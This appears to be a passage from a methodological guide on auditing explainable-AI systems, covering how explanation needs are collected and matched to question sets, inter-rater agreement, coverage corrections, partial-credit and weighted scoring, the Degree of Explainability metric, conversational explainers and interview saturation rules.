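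People's behaviour and reactions can also suggest that they need an explanation. In the survey by Deters and colleagues, participants described how they had behaved and felt when they needed one. From the answers, the researchers compiled 17 signs in people's behaviour, eight in events within the system, and 14 in emotions or physical reactions. The signs include going back and forth between screens and entering the wrong password several times. Software could record many of these without asking users any questions. Such records would show when someone may need an explanation, but would give only a rough idea of what they want to know. The signs also come from people's memories, so someone would first have to check them against actual use.

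Think-aloud sessions, like those in which Sipos and colleagues watched art historians search for images, give more detail. The researcher hears the confusion as it happens and knows what was on the screen. These sessions require working software, however, and someone to sit through each one.

### Reading a description of the software

Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues tested whether people can find their explanation needs by reading a use case table in *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (2027, preprint released November 2026). A use case table describes one task step by step, with what the user does, how the system responds, and extra steps for when something goes wrong. Developers often write these tables before there is any working software.

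Thirteen employees of the German electricity grid company Avacon Netz each read 12 tables, six for Microsoft Teams and six for Envilio, a program for designing electrical grids. Every step had a box beside it where they could write down anything they needed explained. The researchers identified 173 separate remarks, discarded 20 that expressed no need (such as "very good"), and counted the remaining 153 as explanation needs. Two coders sorted the remarks into types with an agreement of 0.72 (kappa), which suggests that most were clear enough without a follow-up question.

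This comes to about 12 needs per person in 40 to 50 minutes. The IT company interviewees who had the list from the start also named about 12 each, including duplicates, in somewhat less time, but they needed an interviewer. Burgath and colleagues had likewise explained the taxonomy to everyone beforehand, so their results don't show how many needs people would find in the tables without a list.

The document also influenced which needs came up. System behaviour accounted for 67 of the 153 needs and interaction for 52, whereas interaction came well ahead in the survey of everyday software by Droste and colleagues. Use case tables contain many statements about what the system does, which prompt questions about its behaviour. They don't show what the screen looks like, and only one need concerned the user interface.

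Readers wrote down 105 needs for Envilio, which was new to the company, and 48 for the familiar Teams, even though the Teams tables had slightly more steps. This is reassuring, because people should have more questions about software they don't know. But Burgath and colleagues suggest that readers may have forgotten some of the steps they perform in Teams, and so asked about things that would never puzzle them in use. They plan to test whether the needs people write beside a table also arise when those people use the software.

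Usability research gives some reason to doubt that documents alone reveal everything people will need explained. Burgath and colleagues cite an experiment by Hornbæk and colleagues in which usability experts inspected use cases to predict what problems users would have, while other people tried the system and thought aloud. Of all the problem types identified, 24% were found by both methods, 34% only by the think-aloud test, and 42% only by the inspection. The inspection therefore predicted about two fifths of the problem types that came up in the think-aloud test (24% out of 58%). The 42% could be real problems that the test participants didn't run into, or problems that the experts imagined, and the overlap figures can't separate the two. Explanation needs may not follow the same pattern, especially as the readers at Avacon Netz were users of the software rather than outside experts. Until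 someone runs the same comparison for explanation needs, a team that collects them from documents should expect to find others once people start using the system.

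## Matching a need to a question

Before an auditor can say that a question set covers 60 of 96 needs, someone has to decide, for each need, whether any question in the set asks for the same thing. Even trained people working from written definitions often disagree about this, so a coverage figure depends partly on who did the matching and which rules they followed.

Suppose a bank refuses an applicant and she writes back, "You approved me last year and I earn more now, so what changed? And will other lenders find out?" An auditor has to decide how many needs the message contains, how closely a listed question must resemble each need to count as a match, which category each need belongs to, and what to do if a colleague disagrees.

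### Splitting a statement into needs

The November 2026 taxonomy study by Obaidi and colleagues has a useful rule for deciding when to split a message into separate needs. The coder writes down the question that an answer would resolve. If answering it would leave another distinct question open, there are two needs, but repeated descriptions of the same gap count once. For example, one app reviewer asked what had happened to the music and later asked why there was no comet, which makes two needs. The applicant's message also contains two, about what changed and who will know. Her remarks about last year and her income only explain why she is surprised.

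If the bank's set matches only the first of the message's two needs, it covers 50% of them, but a coder who counted only one need would record 100% or 0%.

Splitting matters little for short notes. Burgath and colleagues split 165 notes on use case tables into only 173 parts. It matters more for app reviews, which often contain several needs. Nobody has yet tested whether two people would split those reviews in the same way, though Obaidi and colleagues recommend that future studies test this.

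### How close a match must be

People find it easier to agree on broad categories than on narrow ones. In *Automating Explanation Need Management in App Reviews*, four support staff at a navigation company sorted 25 reviews into the subcategories of a taxonomy. They chose the same subcategory as the researchers 37% of the time, and found the number of subcategories overwhelming. When the researchers merged the subcategories into broader ones, agreement rose to 62%.

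Broad categories therefore make matching more consistent, but they also inflate coverage. A stricter test is whether a good answer to the listed question would satisfy the person who voiced the need. A list of the factors behind the refusal would be a good answer to "Why did you refuse me?", but it might not tell the applicant what had changed since last year. Her need would then not match the question, even though it clearly belongs in the category "Why".

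### Needs that fit several headings

Some needs belong under more than one heading because they have several properties at once. Obaidi and colleagues give the example "Why was the offline mode removed after the latest update?", which concerns an update, the removal of a feature and a particular part of the system. A coder who has to choose one heading loses the others. Their taxonomy therefore gives each need four labels, one for each of these dimensions:

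- **Time aspect:** whether the need concerns an update or future plans.
- **Unexpected behaviour:** whether the app lost data, slowed down or gave a wrong result.
- **Software feature:** whether the user wants a new feature, is asking about a changed one, or is confused by an existing one.
- **System aspect:** the subject of the need, such as logging in, advertising or the price.

Other needs seem to fit several headings because their wording is ambiguous. In the robot study by Wachowiak and colleagues, one participant wrote, "Are you able to tell me if we're low on forks". The question could be about the robot's abilities or about the forks, and only the participant could say which. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest asking participants for examples of answers that would satisfy them. Asking participants to pick the category themselves is less promising, since *Addressing the Selection Problem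 in Explainable AI* (2026) argues that we can't assume users can classify their own questions reliably.

Questions in a set can also overlap. Sipos and colleagues found that two of the XAI Question Bank's questions kept fitting the same statements. Overlap affects coverage by category but not overall coverage, because a need counts as covered whether it matches one question or three. The overall figure changes only when coders disagree about whether a need matches any question at all.

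### Kappa

Two coders who both say "match" most of the time will often agree by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the coders would agree if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

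In the taxonomy study, for example, two raters each decided which of 104 reviews should get the label "Unclarity", meaning confusion about a feature.

| | Rater 2: applies | Rater 2: does not apply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: applies | 40 | 29 | 69 |
| Rater 1: does not apply | 6 | 29 | 35 |
| Total | 46 | 58 | 104 |

The two raters agreed on 69 reviews, or 66.3%; both applied the label to 40 and both withheld it from 29. Rater 1 used the label for 66.3% of reviews and rater 2 for 44.2%, so by chance both would apply it to 29.3% and both would withhold it from 18.8%. Chance agreement is therefore 48.1%, and kappa is (0.663 − 0.481) / (1 − 0.481), or 0.35.

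By a common convention, agreement scores from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", those up to 0.60 "moderate" and those up to 0.80 "substantial". Anyone measuring coverage should also look at each rater's totals. If "Unclarity" were the only item in a question set, the set's coverage would be 66% according to one rater and 44% according to the other.

Studies use different versions of kappa, so their values aren't always comparable. The robot study's 0.77 is Cohen's kappa, which uses the formula above. The 0.72 in the study of use case tables comes from a version that calculates chance agreement from the number of categories alone. A third version, Fleiss' kappa, can be used with more than two raters.

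### The November 2026 taxonomy study

Obaidi and colleagues chose the 104 reviews to include as many kinds of need as possible. The two raters, one of whom supervised the taxonomy's development, independently gave each review one label in each dimension.

| Dimension | Agreement | Kappa | 95% interval for kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time aspect | 97.1% | 0.91 | 0.79–1.00 |
| Unexpected behaviour | 77.9% | 0.61 | 0.46–0.74 |
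| Software feature | 64.4% | 0.47 | 0.33–0.60 |
| System aspect | 62.5% | 0.58 | 0.47–0.68 |

Overall, the raters agreed on 314 of 416 labels (75%), but they agreed on all four labels for only 35 of the 104 reviews (34%). The second figure is so much lower because a single disagreement is enough to exclude a review. If disagreements in the four dimensions were unrelated, the expected figure would be about 30%, the product of the four agreement rates.

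Many of the disagreements were of a kind that affects coverage. All 23 about unexpected behaviour were over whether a review described any, and none were over which type it described. Of the 37 about software features, 27 were over whether the review showed confusion about a feature or didn't concern a feature.

Obaidi and colleagues then revised the labels and wrote clearer guidelines. Three other raters, whom they had trained, applied the refined scheme to a separate set of 5,004 reviews. On 3,185 passages that contained needs, the raters' agreement (Fleiss' kappa) varied by category, from 0.25 to 0.83 for system aspect and from 0.41 to 0.71 for the other dimensions.

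The lowest value, 0.25, was for "Meta", a label for needs too vague to place. The raters agreed on it 98% of the time, but mostly because it clearly didn't apply to most passages. "Feature Confusion" had a value of 0.41, but at least one rater gave it to 1,351 passages, so rarity doesn't explain the low agreement. People seem to find it hard to tell when a user is confused about a feature.

The two rounds used different reviews and raters, so comparing them doesn't show how much the revision helped. In the second round, the needs were identified before the raters' labels were compared, so the kappa values don't measure disagreement about what counts as a need.

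The study doesn't show that the taxonomy covers what people need explained, and Obaidi and colleagues state that their evaluation "does not estimate population coverage". Every category was used, but people could have other needs that nobody identified in the reviews or that arise with other apps. Gaps would also be slow to show up, because every need must receive a system aspect label and there is no label for a need that is clear but fits none of the categories.

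### Settling disagreements

Sipos and colleagues had three coders discuss every label until they agreed, while Burgath and colleagues brought in a third coder to resolve disputes between two others. Either method produces a single set of labels, but readers who see only those labels can't tell how many of the decisions were close. In the navigation study, two engineers reached a kappa of 0.61 before discussing their labels. Of their 55 disagreements, 21 were between "Business" and "Meta information", and they settled nearly all of these as "Business", which may be the best choice.

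Obaidi and colleagues recommend keeping both coders' original judgements, recording the alternative label with the reasons for it, and flagging unresolved cases. An auditor who does this can calculate coverage for each coder's original matches and report the range alongside the agreed figure.

### How matching errors bias coverage

Matching errors don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose a question set truly covers 60 of 100 needs. A coder recognises 95% of the covered needs (57) but also wrongly matches 30% of the 40 uncovered ones (12) to a question. Measured coverage is then 69%, nine points too high.

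A false-match rate of 30% is plausible because a coder who searches a long list of general questions will usually find something close. For example, a coder might match "What is a hard inquiry?" to the Question Bank's question about machine learning terms, even though "hard inquiry" is a credit term.

Let C be true coverage, M measured coverage, s the share of covered needs that the coder recognises, and f the share of uncovered needs that the coder wrongly matches. Then:

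M = sC + f(1 − C)

Solving for C gives the correction:

C = (M − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this is (0.69 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), which gives back 0.60. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Chen, Lu and colleagues study its use for correcting the judgements of language models in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

The bias is largest for question sets that cover few needs. With the same error rates, a set that truly covers 20% of needs would appear to cover 43%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in content moderation, where false positives cause most of the error when violations are rare. The errors also make question sets look more alike. Two sets with true coverage of 60% and 40% would measure 69% and 56%, shrinking the difference from 20 points to 13.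 When true coverage is above about 86%, missed matches outnumber false ones, so measured coverage is too low.

To estimate s and f, the auditor needs a calibration set, a sample of needs that people have carefully matched by hand. It should be a random sample of the needs in the audit, because error rates from whichever examples are easiest to obtain can make the correction wrong. It also has to be fairly large, because with only 40 uncovered needs, an observed false-match rate of 30% could easily reflect a true rate of 20% or 40%. If M is 69% and s is 95%, those true rates would give corrected coverage of 65% and 53%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s and f are close together, because the formula then divides by nearly zero.

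Prediction-powered inference is a simpler alternative. If coverage in the calibration set is 69% according to the coder or model and 60% according to the careful matching, the auditor subtracts nine points from the figure for the full set of needs. Chen and colleagues found this more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. The nine-point correction applies only to this set of needs, but the auditor could reuse s and f for another set if the errors occur at the same rates.

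Both methods treat the careful matching as correct. If two careful people would put coverage at 66% and 44%, a correction can only reproduce one person's standard more consistently, not show which of them is right.

### Automatic matching

Software can match needs to questions much faster than people can. Obaidi and colleagues leave labelling with language models to future work, so the best recent evidence comes from simpler methods and related tasks.

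The researchers in the navigation study tried assigning categories to reviews by looking for particular words. Their broader filter found 41% of the correct categories, and 51% of the categories it assigned were right. A narrower filter was right more often (67%) but found only 23%. The researchers built the filters from already-sorted reviews of the same apps, and say they wouldn't be suitable for new apps.

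Language models do much better at matching questions to a fixed set of functions, each of which supplies one kind of explanation. *SimXAI* has 11 functions based on the Question Bank. A small open model picked the right one for 86% of 462 single questions, and for 88% to 96% of questions in three small sets of dialogues. *Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on questions about a building's energy use, with 20 functions. On two overlapping sets of 100 questions, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 94% and 93% of the time, and GPT-5 mini was right 74% and 79% of the time. Language models wrote 80 of the questions in each set, and people checked them. All these models are small or dated by the standards of late 2026, so current ones would probably do better.

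These accuracy figures don't translate directly into error rates for coverage. A model that picks "Why" for a "Why not" question has made a mistake, but the need still counts as covered. More seriously, neither study's main results include a separate false-match rate for questions that no function can answer. A model that always picked some function could score well when nearly every test question has a matching function, but in a coverage audit it would make any question set appear to cover everything.

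Sorting can also be harder with other kinds of text. In *GitReq* (2026), GPT-5.2 sorted 6,302 texts about software requirements by type without training examples. It scored 0.64 out of 1 on macro F1, which balances missed and wrong labels and gives every category equal weight. It did well on performance and security requirements but had difficulty with rare categories such as maintainability. Requirements aren't explanation needs, so this result is only a rough guide.

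An auditor who uses a language model to match needs to questions should include "no match" as an option and test the model on needs known to fall outside the set. For the Question Bank, the test could start with the statements behind the 11 questions that Sipos and colleagues had to add. If the model matches many of these statements to the original 49 questions, its coverage figure will be too high.

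## Scoring how much of a question set an explanation answers

Once an auditor has marked every question, the simplest score is the number of questions answered divided by the number in the set. In the audit of IBM's credit approval demonstration, the explanation for refused applicants fully answered one question out of nine (11%), and the whole tutorial answered five (56%).

This ratio gives no credit for partial answers. The applicant's explanation had three and the tutorial had four. Counting each as half a point raises the scores to 28% and 78%, and counting each as a full point raises them to 44% and 100%. A percentage therefore means little unless the auditor says how they counted partial answers.

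### Degrees of partial credit

A finer scale can separate a nearly sufficient answer from a vague hint. *An Empirical Study on Compliance with Ranking Transparency in the Software Documentation* (Sovrano, Lognoul and Bacchelli, 2024) used one to assess how well six online platforms explain their rankings to businesses. EU law requires marketplaces and search engines to disclose the main parameters that decide where an offer or a website appears. A legal expert turned the law and the European Commission's guidelines into 17 questions for marketplaces and 19 for search engines, such as whether the documentation explains how payments affect ranking. Three legal experts, including the one who wrote the questions, scored how well the documentation answered each question, from 1 (not at all) through 3 (partly) to 5 (satisfactorily).

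The table shows the experts' average scores, the same averages rescaled so that 1 becomes 0% and 5 becomes 100%, and the share of questions that most of the experts scored 3 or higher.

| Platform | Average score | Rescaled | Questions at least partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing | 3.54 | 64% | 74% |
| Tripadvisor | 2.63 | 41% | 59% |
| Amazon | 2.57 | 39% | 65% |
| Google | 2.09 | 27% | 32% |
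| Booking | 1.75 | 19% | 6% |
| Yahoo | 1.23 | 6% | 5% |

Tripadvisor has a higher average score than Amazon but answers a smaller share of the questions. A few very good answers can raise the average, but the share depends on how many answers reach the pass mark. Neither figure shows whether a platform complies with the law, because the checklist requires a positive answer to every question.

The score also depends on who marks the answers. Sovrano and colleagues asked 134 people without legal training to rate Tripadvisor's and Booking's documentation on four of the questions. These readers and the experts agreed on which platform did better on each question, but the readers saw much smaller differences. Their averages across the four questions were 3.5 for Tripadvisor and 3.4 for Booking, compared with the experts' 3.6 and 2.2. With a pass mark of 3, Booking would pass three of the four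 questions on the readers' ratings and one on the experts'. The experts compared each answer with a legal standard, and fewer than half of the readers spent more than five minutes on the documentation.

### Weights

Some questions matter more than others, and an auditor can give them more weight:

score = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here m is the mark for a question (1, 0.5 or 0) and w is its weight. The weight can depend on how often people ask the question, how important they consider it, or whether the law requires an answer.

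Counts from the hospital project can stand in for how often applicants ask each type of question. All nine clinicians interviewed asked a "Why" question, six asked a "How to be that" question, five an "Input" question and four a "Performance" question. The calculation below uses these counts as weights and gives the other categories a weight of zero.

The design practitioners at IBM put "Why" and "Why not" near the top in importance and the three categories about hypothetical changes low. Weights of 3 for the first group, 1 for the second and 2 for everything else would reflect that order, though the numbers are arbitrary. Average ratings could be used directly as weights instead, but in the household robot study they ranged only from 3.53 to 4.01 across question types, so the weights would be nearly equal.

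The GDPR's rule on automated decisions mainly concerns "Why" and "How (global)" questions, so when scoring for legal duty, those two get a weight of 1 and the rest get 0.

| Scoring rule | Applicant's explanation | Whole tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Full answers only, equal weights | 11% | 56% |
| Half credit for partial answers, equal weights | 28% | 78% |
| Half credit, weighted by frequency | 31% | 88% |
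| Half credit, weighted by importance | 35% | 85% |
| Half credit, weighted by legal duty | 25% | 75% |
| Full answers only, weighted by legal duty | 0% | 50% |

The last row is fairer for a legal duty, because a lender that gives half of a required explanation has not complied. Even the 50% doesn't mean the tutorial half complies.

In this audit, the applicant's score depends less on the weights than on how partial answers are counted. No choice of weights would put the applicant's explanation ahead of the tutorial, because the tutorial did at least as well on every question. Weights matter more when two explanations answer different questions well. Suppose one refusal letter fully answers only "Why" and "How to be that", while another fully answers only "Input", "Output" and "Performance". The second letter scores higher with equal weights (33% to 22%), but the first scores higher when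 the questions are weighted by the hospital's frequencies (63% to 38%).

If an auditor doesn't choose weights, the number of questions on each topic determines how much it counts. The XAI Question Bank has seven "Input" questions and three "Why" questions, so an audit that counts every question equally gives "Input" more than twice the weight of "Why". The checklist for marketplaces has separate questions about why certain parameters are the main ones instead of others and why the platform selected them, so a platform that never explains its choice of parameters loses points twice. Publishing the mark for each question alongside the total lets readers apply their own weights.

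### How Degree of Explainability works

Marking explanations by hand is slow, and markers disagree, so Sovrano and Vitali designed an automatic score, Degree of Explainability (DoX), which estimates how much of a text is relevant to a large set of generic questions. The idea comes from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who held that explaining means answering a question intending to produce understanding. Sovrano and Vitali take this to involve answering other basic questions along with the main one. For example, if someone asks how you are, "I am good" answers the question but becomes an explanation only when you add why.

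The auditor starts by listing the aspects the text should explain. In Sovrano and Vitali's example about heart disease, these are heart, stroke, vessel, disease, angina and symptom.

The software combines each aspect with a set of general question types, called archetypal questions, to produce questions such as "What is angina?" and "Why a stroke?" The types come from two areas of linguistics. Eight come from research on the meaning of sentences: what, who, how, where, when, which, whose and why. Linguists have shown that pairs of such questions and answers can represent who did what to whom in a sentence. The other 17 come from discourse theory, which studies how the parts of a text fit together. Each link it describes between statements, such as "because" or "unless", can become a question, such as "what is the reason?" or "unless what?" With six aspects, these 25 types would make 150 questions.

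Next, a grammar parser splits the text into details, which are short clauses about one or more aspects. A language model scores how relevant each detail about an aspect is to each question about that aspect. It turns the question into one list of numbers, turns the detail and its surrounding passage into another, and measures how similar the two lists are. Its developers trained it to produce similar lists for questions and their correct answers.

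Details that score below a threshold do not count, and Sovrano and Vitali found that a threshold of 0.15 worked well. The software also removes repetition. If one detail is that P is the probability of having heart disease and another is that the score P is the probability of having a disease, the software keeps only the first, which is more relevant to "What is probability P?"

The remaining scores go through three calculations:

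P(a, q) = sum of the relevance scores of the details about aspect a, for question type q

R(q) = sum of P(a, q) over all aspects / number of aspects

average DoX = sum of R(q) over all question types / number of question types

One of Sovrano and Vitali's test sentences, which explains that angina occurs when part of the heart is short of oxygen, has an average DoX of 0.29. Questions about causes and effects score highest, with 0.59 for "what effect" and 0.57 for "why", while "who" and "when" score zero. The 0.57 is an average over six aspects, so the relevance scores for "why" must have added up to about 3.4. Each score is at most 1, which means the software counted several overlapping pieces of this one sentence. A sentence about getting an article accepted by a journal scores zero for every question because it contains nothing about any of the six aspects.

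### What the experiments on DoX show

Sovrano and Vitali first tested DoX by removing explanations from IBM's credit approval system and from a system that predicted heart disease. The heart disease system used a method called TreeSHAP to show how much each factor, such as cholesterol, contributed to a patient's risk. Each system's text mentioned 100% of the aspects on the list with the explanations, but only 48% for heart disease and 43% for credit without them. The table shows the average DoX calculated with two language models.

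| System | Explanation method's output | MiniLM | Universal Sentence Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | Removed | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Credit approval | Included | 1.52 | 0.86 |
| Heart disease | Removed | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Heart disease | Included | 1.49 | 0.84 |

In every case, DoX was higher with the explanation method's output than without it. Deleting that output was bound to lower the score, because the aspects were the things that the systems and their explanation methods were meant to explain, such as "the relative importance of factors". Sovrano and Vitali acknowledge that comparing an explained system with an unexplained one is a naive case.

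They then turned to two user studies with 192 participants in total. In one, 103 people took the seven-question quiz about the credit system, using either the standard page or the version linked to other web pages. In the other, 89 students took an 18-question quiz about the heart disease predictor, using either the standard page or one of three versions with material from 103 more web pages. One version was a document of over 50 pages, and the other two were interactive.

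The standard pages scored 29% on a simple ratio of questions answered for credit (two of seven) and 17% for heart disease (three of 18). The versions with extra material answered every question, except for one interactive version that missed one heart disease question. In both studies, people with the extra material scored significantly higher on the quiz questions that the standard pages couldn't answer. DoX, computed with MiniLM, was also higher with the extra material, rising from 1.19 to 18.75 for credit and from 0.21 to 21.59 for heart disease.

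Sovrano and Vitali conclude that DoX measures explainability. The results are consistent with that, but also with DoX measuring the amount of relevant text. By their estimate, the standard pages held about a hundredth of the information in the other versions. For heart disease, DoX rose about a hundredfold, while the number of quiz questions answered rose sixfold. A better test would compare texts of the same length that answer different numbers of questions.

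The score also depends heavily on the list of aspects. For the second experiment, Sovrano and Vitali took the aspects from the quizzes, and the score of the standard heart disease page dropped from 1.49 to 0.21. DoX scores are therefore comparable only if they are computed from the same aspects.

### Objections to DoX

DoX has no maximum, so it isn't a proportion. An auditor can't tell from a score of 1.52 whether a text answers most of the questions or very few. Sovrano and Vitali reply that turning DoX into a proportion would require knowing how many details every possible text on the subject could contain. They also rejected averaging over details instead of adding them up, because long texts couldn't then be compared with short ones. This is a reasonable defence of DoX for ranking texts, but it means DoX can't replace answer coverage.

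A false statement can raise a DoX score as much as a true one. IBM's demonstration gave the refused applicant three targets that no one could meet at the same time, and the text describing them would still count toward the score. Sovrano and Vitali say that truth and explainability are different properties, since a good explanation may turn out to be wrong. They say auditors should use DoX together with a measure of correctness.

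DoX also gives every question type the same weight, even though practitioners generally consider "why" more important than "whose". Sovrano and Vitali acknowledge this but argue that any other weighting would be subjective, so a plain average is probably the only objective option. However, equal weights count time about twice as much as cause, because at least six of the 25 types concern time (when, since when, until when, before what, after what and while what) and three directly concern reasons or results.

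Changing the language model can change the ranking of question types as well as the size of the scores. For the heart disease system with TreeSHAP, "why" ranked first of the eight basic question types with MiniLM but seventh with the Universal Sentence Encoder. Sovrano and Vitali point out that the average score increased as expected with both models, and suggest that a thorough assessment might use several standard models. That may be enough for the average, but an auditor couldn't use the scores for individual question types to find out which questions a text covers poorly.

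The scores for "who" are another reason for doubt. The credit system's explanation method is designed to show which factors led to a refusal and what would change it, so adding its output should help much more with "why" than with "who". With MiniLM, the score for "why" rose from 0.46 to 1.53, and the score for "who" rose from 0.47 to 1.45. With the other model, "who" ended up slightly higher than "why", at 0.68 to 0.64. Sovrano and Vitali do not discuss this pattern. Most likely, the models mainly detect a shared topic, so they rate a clause about a refused loan as relevant to almost any question about the loan.

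### Using DoX to check documentation

The study of online platforms tested DoX as part of an audit tool. For each checklist question, a search program picked the 20 passages most likely to contain an answer. GPT-4 discarded the wrong ones and combined the rest into an answer beginning with "yes" or "no". DoX then scored how much that answer explained.

The tool's yes-or-no answers agreed with most of the experts on 69 of the 108 combinations of platform and question (64%). ChatGPT 3.5, an older model, did equally well without DoX by reading the documents in sections. GPT-4 used in the same way managed 54%, about the same as random answers. Sovrano and colleagues also tested a rule that always answered "yes", which agreed with the experts 40% of the time. A rule that always answered "no" would have agreed on 65 combinations (60%), only four fewer than the best tools. All of these models date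 from 2023, so current ones would probably do better, but they would still need to be compared with "always no".

The tool's numerical scores were more useful than its yes-or-no answers. Sovrano and colleagues multiplied DoX by the relevance of the best passage, and the resulting score tended to be higher for questions the experts considered answered. If an auditor picked one answered and one unanswered question at random, the answered one would have the higher score about 77% of the time. The scores are therefore accurate enough to decide which questions a person should check first, and Sovrano and colleagues recommend using such tools alongside legal experts.

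### Systems built to answer the Question Bank

A conversational system can fail to answer a listed question because it has no answer or because it doesn't recognise the question. Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2022), in *From Black Boxes to Conversations*, provide evidence on both. They built a chat agent around the XAI Question Bank and looked for a source of answers to each question. Their version has 73 questions because they count variants separately, including 11 about how the system will change over time. The table groups the questions by answer source.

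| Source of the answer | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation method | 19 | 26% |
| Records about the data or the model | 23 | 32% |
| Running the model on a new case | 3 | 4% |
| Information from elsewhere, such as how people use the system or how it performs over time | 16 | 22% |
| No method that met their criteria | 12 | 16% |

Only about a quarter of the questions have a suitable explanation method, and nearly a third depend on good record-keeping. The 12 without a method include why the system uses, or doesn't use, certain data, features or rules. An agent with complete records could answer 45 of the 73 questions (62%), leaving out those 12 and the 16 that need outside information.

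The agent would still have to recognise the questions it has answers for. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on reworded versions of the listed questions, and it identified the right question 72% of the time overall and 85% of the time for questions that need an explanation method. If recognition were equally good for questions with and without answers, the agent would answer about 44% of the list correctly (62% × 72%). It might do worse with real users' questions, because a language model generated the test questions by rewording the originals.

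*XAgent*, by Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, describes the next version, which leaves fewer questions without a reply. When it can't identify a question, it offers the five most similar ones from the list. It also passes questions about terminology to a language model, Llama 2. The developers knew that Llama 2 might make things up, but preferred an inaccurate answer to none. That may keep a conversation going, but an audit that counted replies without checking them would give credit for inaccurate answers.

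In nine interviews, Xuan and colleagues found 63 cases where the explanation a person was looking at could not answer their question. In 34 of these, the person drew an answer from it anyway. For instance, all nine interviewees judged which factors mattered most from curves that show only how the score would change with each factor. An auditor who asked people whether an explanation had answered their question would therefore count many questions as answered when they weren't. The Explanation Navigator, a conversational system that Xuan and colleagues designed, tells people when an explanation can't answer their question and why, then shows them one that can. In an online study with 316 participants, it significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. A truthful "this chart cannot tell you that" deserves its own mark in an audit, because it is more useful than a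 wrong answer or silence.

*SimXAI*, published in October 2026, measures separately whether a system picks the right function and whether it reports the function's output accurately. For one example model, the system's language model picked the right function 92.5% of the time and, when given the correct output, reported it accurately 93.6% of the time. For another, the figures were 96% and 91.5%. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, about 87% of questions about the first model and 88% about the second would get through both steps.

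Even so, the person may not get an answer. One function handles every question about data, so when someone asks where the data came from, the system can choose the correct function and repeat its output faithfully even though the records don't include that information. *SimXAI* also does not check whether the explanation methods are right.

The accompanying user study shows how much the conversation itself can affect people's answers. Thirty people without specialist knowledge used two versions of the TalkToModel system to answer questions about a diabetes model. Both versions had the same data, model and explanation methods, so in principle they could answer the same questions, and a score based only on the information they held would be the same for both. With the original chat component, participants got 59% of the answers right. With *SimXAI* in its place, they got 92% right and needed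 about half as many turns per correct answer.

Newer systems can also respond to questions that nobody listed in advance. *Conversational Explanations* presents one that discusses an explanation freely, and notes that earlier systems handled only a limited set of predefined queries. The newer systems have no built-in list of questions to use as the denominator of a coverage score, so an auditor has to supply one. The auditor also has to check each reply before counting the question as answered, because a language model will usually reply to any question.

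The design of these systems affects what people ask, which can skew frequency weights taken from their usage logs. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) compares assistants that offered the same five explanation methods. Participants used a chart of how predictions change with a single factor about 14 times each on average with two rule-based assistants, which presented their messages in a fixed order, but fewer than four times with an assistant that ran on a language model and shuffled its suggested questions. The paper suggests that the fixed order may have caused the difference. If so, weights taken from the rule-based assistants' logs would partly reflect that order.

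## Estimating the needs that nobody has mentioned

Answer coverage of 100% doesn't show that people's needs are met, because the question set may leave many of them out. Question-set coverage of 100% doesn't show this either, because an auditor can only compare the set with needs that somebody has mentioned.

The needs already collected give some idea of how many are missing. If almost every need came up in only one interview, the next interviewee will probably bring up new ones. If most came up repeatedly, few common ones are probably left to find. Several methods use this pattern to estimate how much is missing or to decide when to stop asking. They come from interview research, codebreaking and ecology, where biologists want to know how many species they failed to see. Software engineers have used one of them, capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects a group of inspectors overlooked.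 Nobody appears to have checked any of these methods' estimates for explanation needs against a known total, so their results are rough guides at best.

### When to stop interviewing

Interview researchers usually aim for saturation, the point at which further participants add few or no new needs. Many simply state that they reached it. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes an early attempt at a firm rule, under which researchers analyse a first batch of, say, ten interviews and stop once three more in a row add no new needs.

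Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, proposed a more flexible rule with three settings. The base size is the number of interviews in the first batch, and the base themes are those found in that batch. The run length is the number of later interviews the researcher checks together for new themes. The threshold is the largest number of new themes in a run, as a share of the base themes, that still counts as saturation.

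Their example uses a base size of four, a run length of two and a threshold of 5%. The first four interviews produce 17, 8, 5 and 7 new themes, for a total of 37 base themes.

| Interviews in the run | New themes | Share of the 37 base themes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 19% |
| 6 and 7 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 11% |
| 7 and 8 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 3% |

The researcher stops after the eighth interview and reports saturation at the sixth, with the seventh and eighth as confirmation. The invented example data cover 20 interviews, and the last eight of these contain four more themes that the researcher would have missed.

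To see how many themes the rule misses, Guest and colleagues applied it to three real sets of 40, 48 and 60 interviews, drawing interviews in random order 10,000 times. With the 5% threshold, it typically stopped after six to eight interviews in the first two sets, not counting the confirming ones. By then the researcher would have found about 80% of the themes in the full set. In the third set, which combined women from Kenya and South Africa, the rule stopped after eight to 12 interviews with only 62% to 71% of the themes. A stricter threshold of no new themes raised these figures to almost 90% in the first two sets and 69% to 76% in the third, while changing the base size made little difference.

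Stopping after two or three interviews in a row with nothing new can therefore leave a quarter of the themes unfound. The real share may be larger, because the full sets of interviews could have missed themes too. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that "we can never know" what later interviews might have added "unless we conduct those five extra interviews".

### How many interviews, and for what

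The number of interviews needed depends on what the researcher wants from them, according to guidelines that *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis* draws from earlier research.

| What the researcher wants | Suggested sample |
|---|---|
| The main themes | 9 interviews or 4 focus groups |
| A full understanding of what the themes mean | 24 interviews or 8 focus groups |
| A theory built from the interviews | 20 to 30 interviews or more |
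| Broad themes that cut across several places | 20 to 40 interviews in each place |
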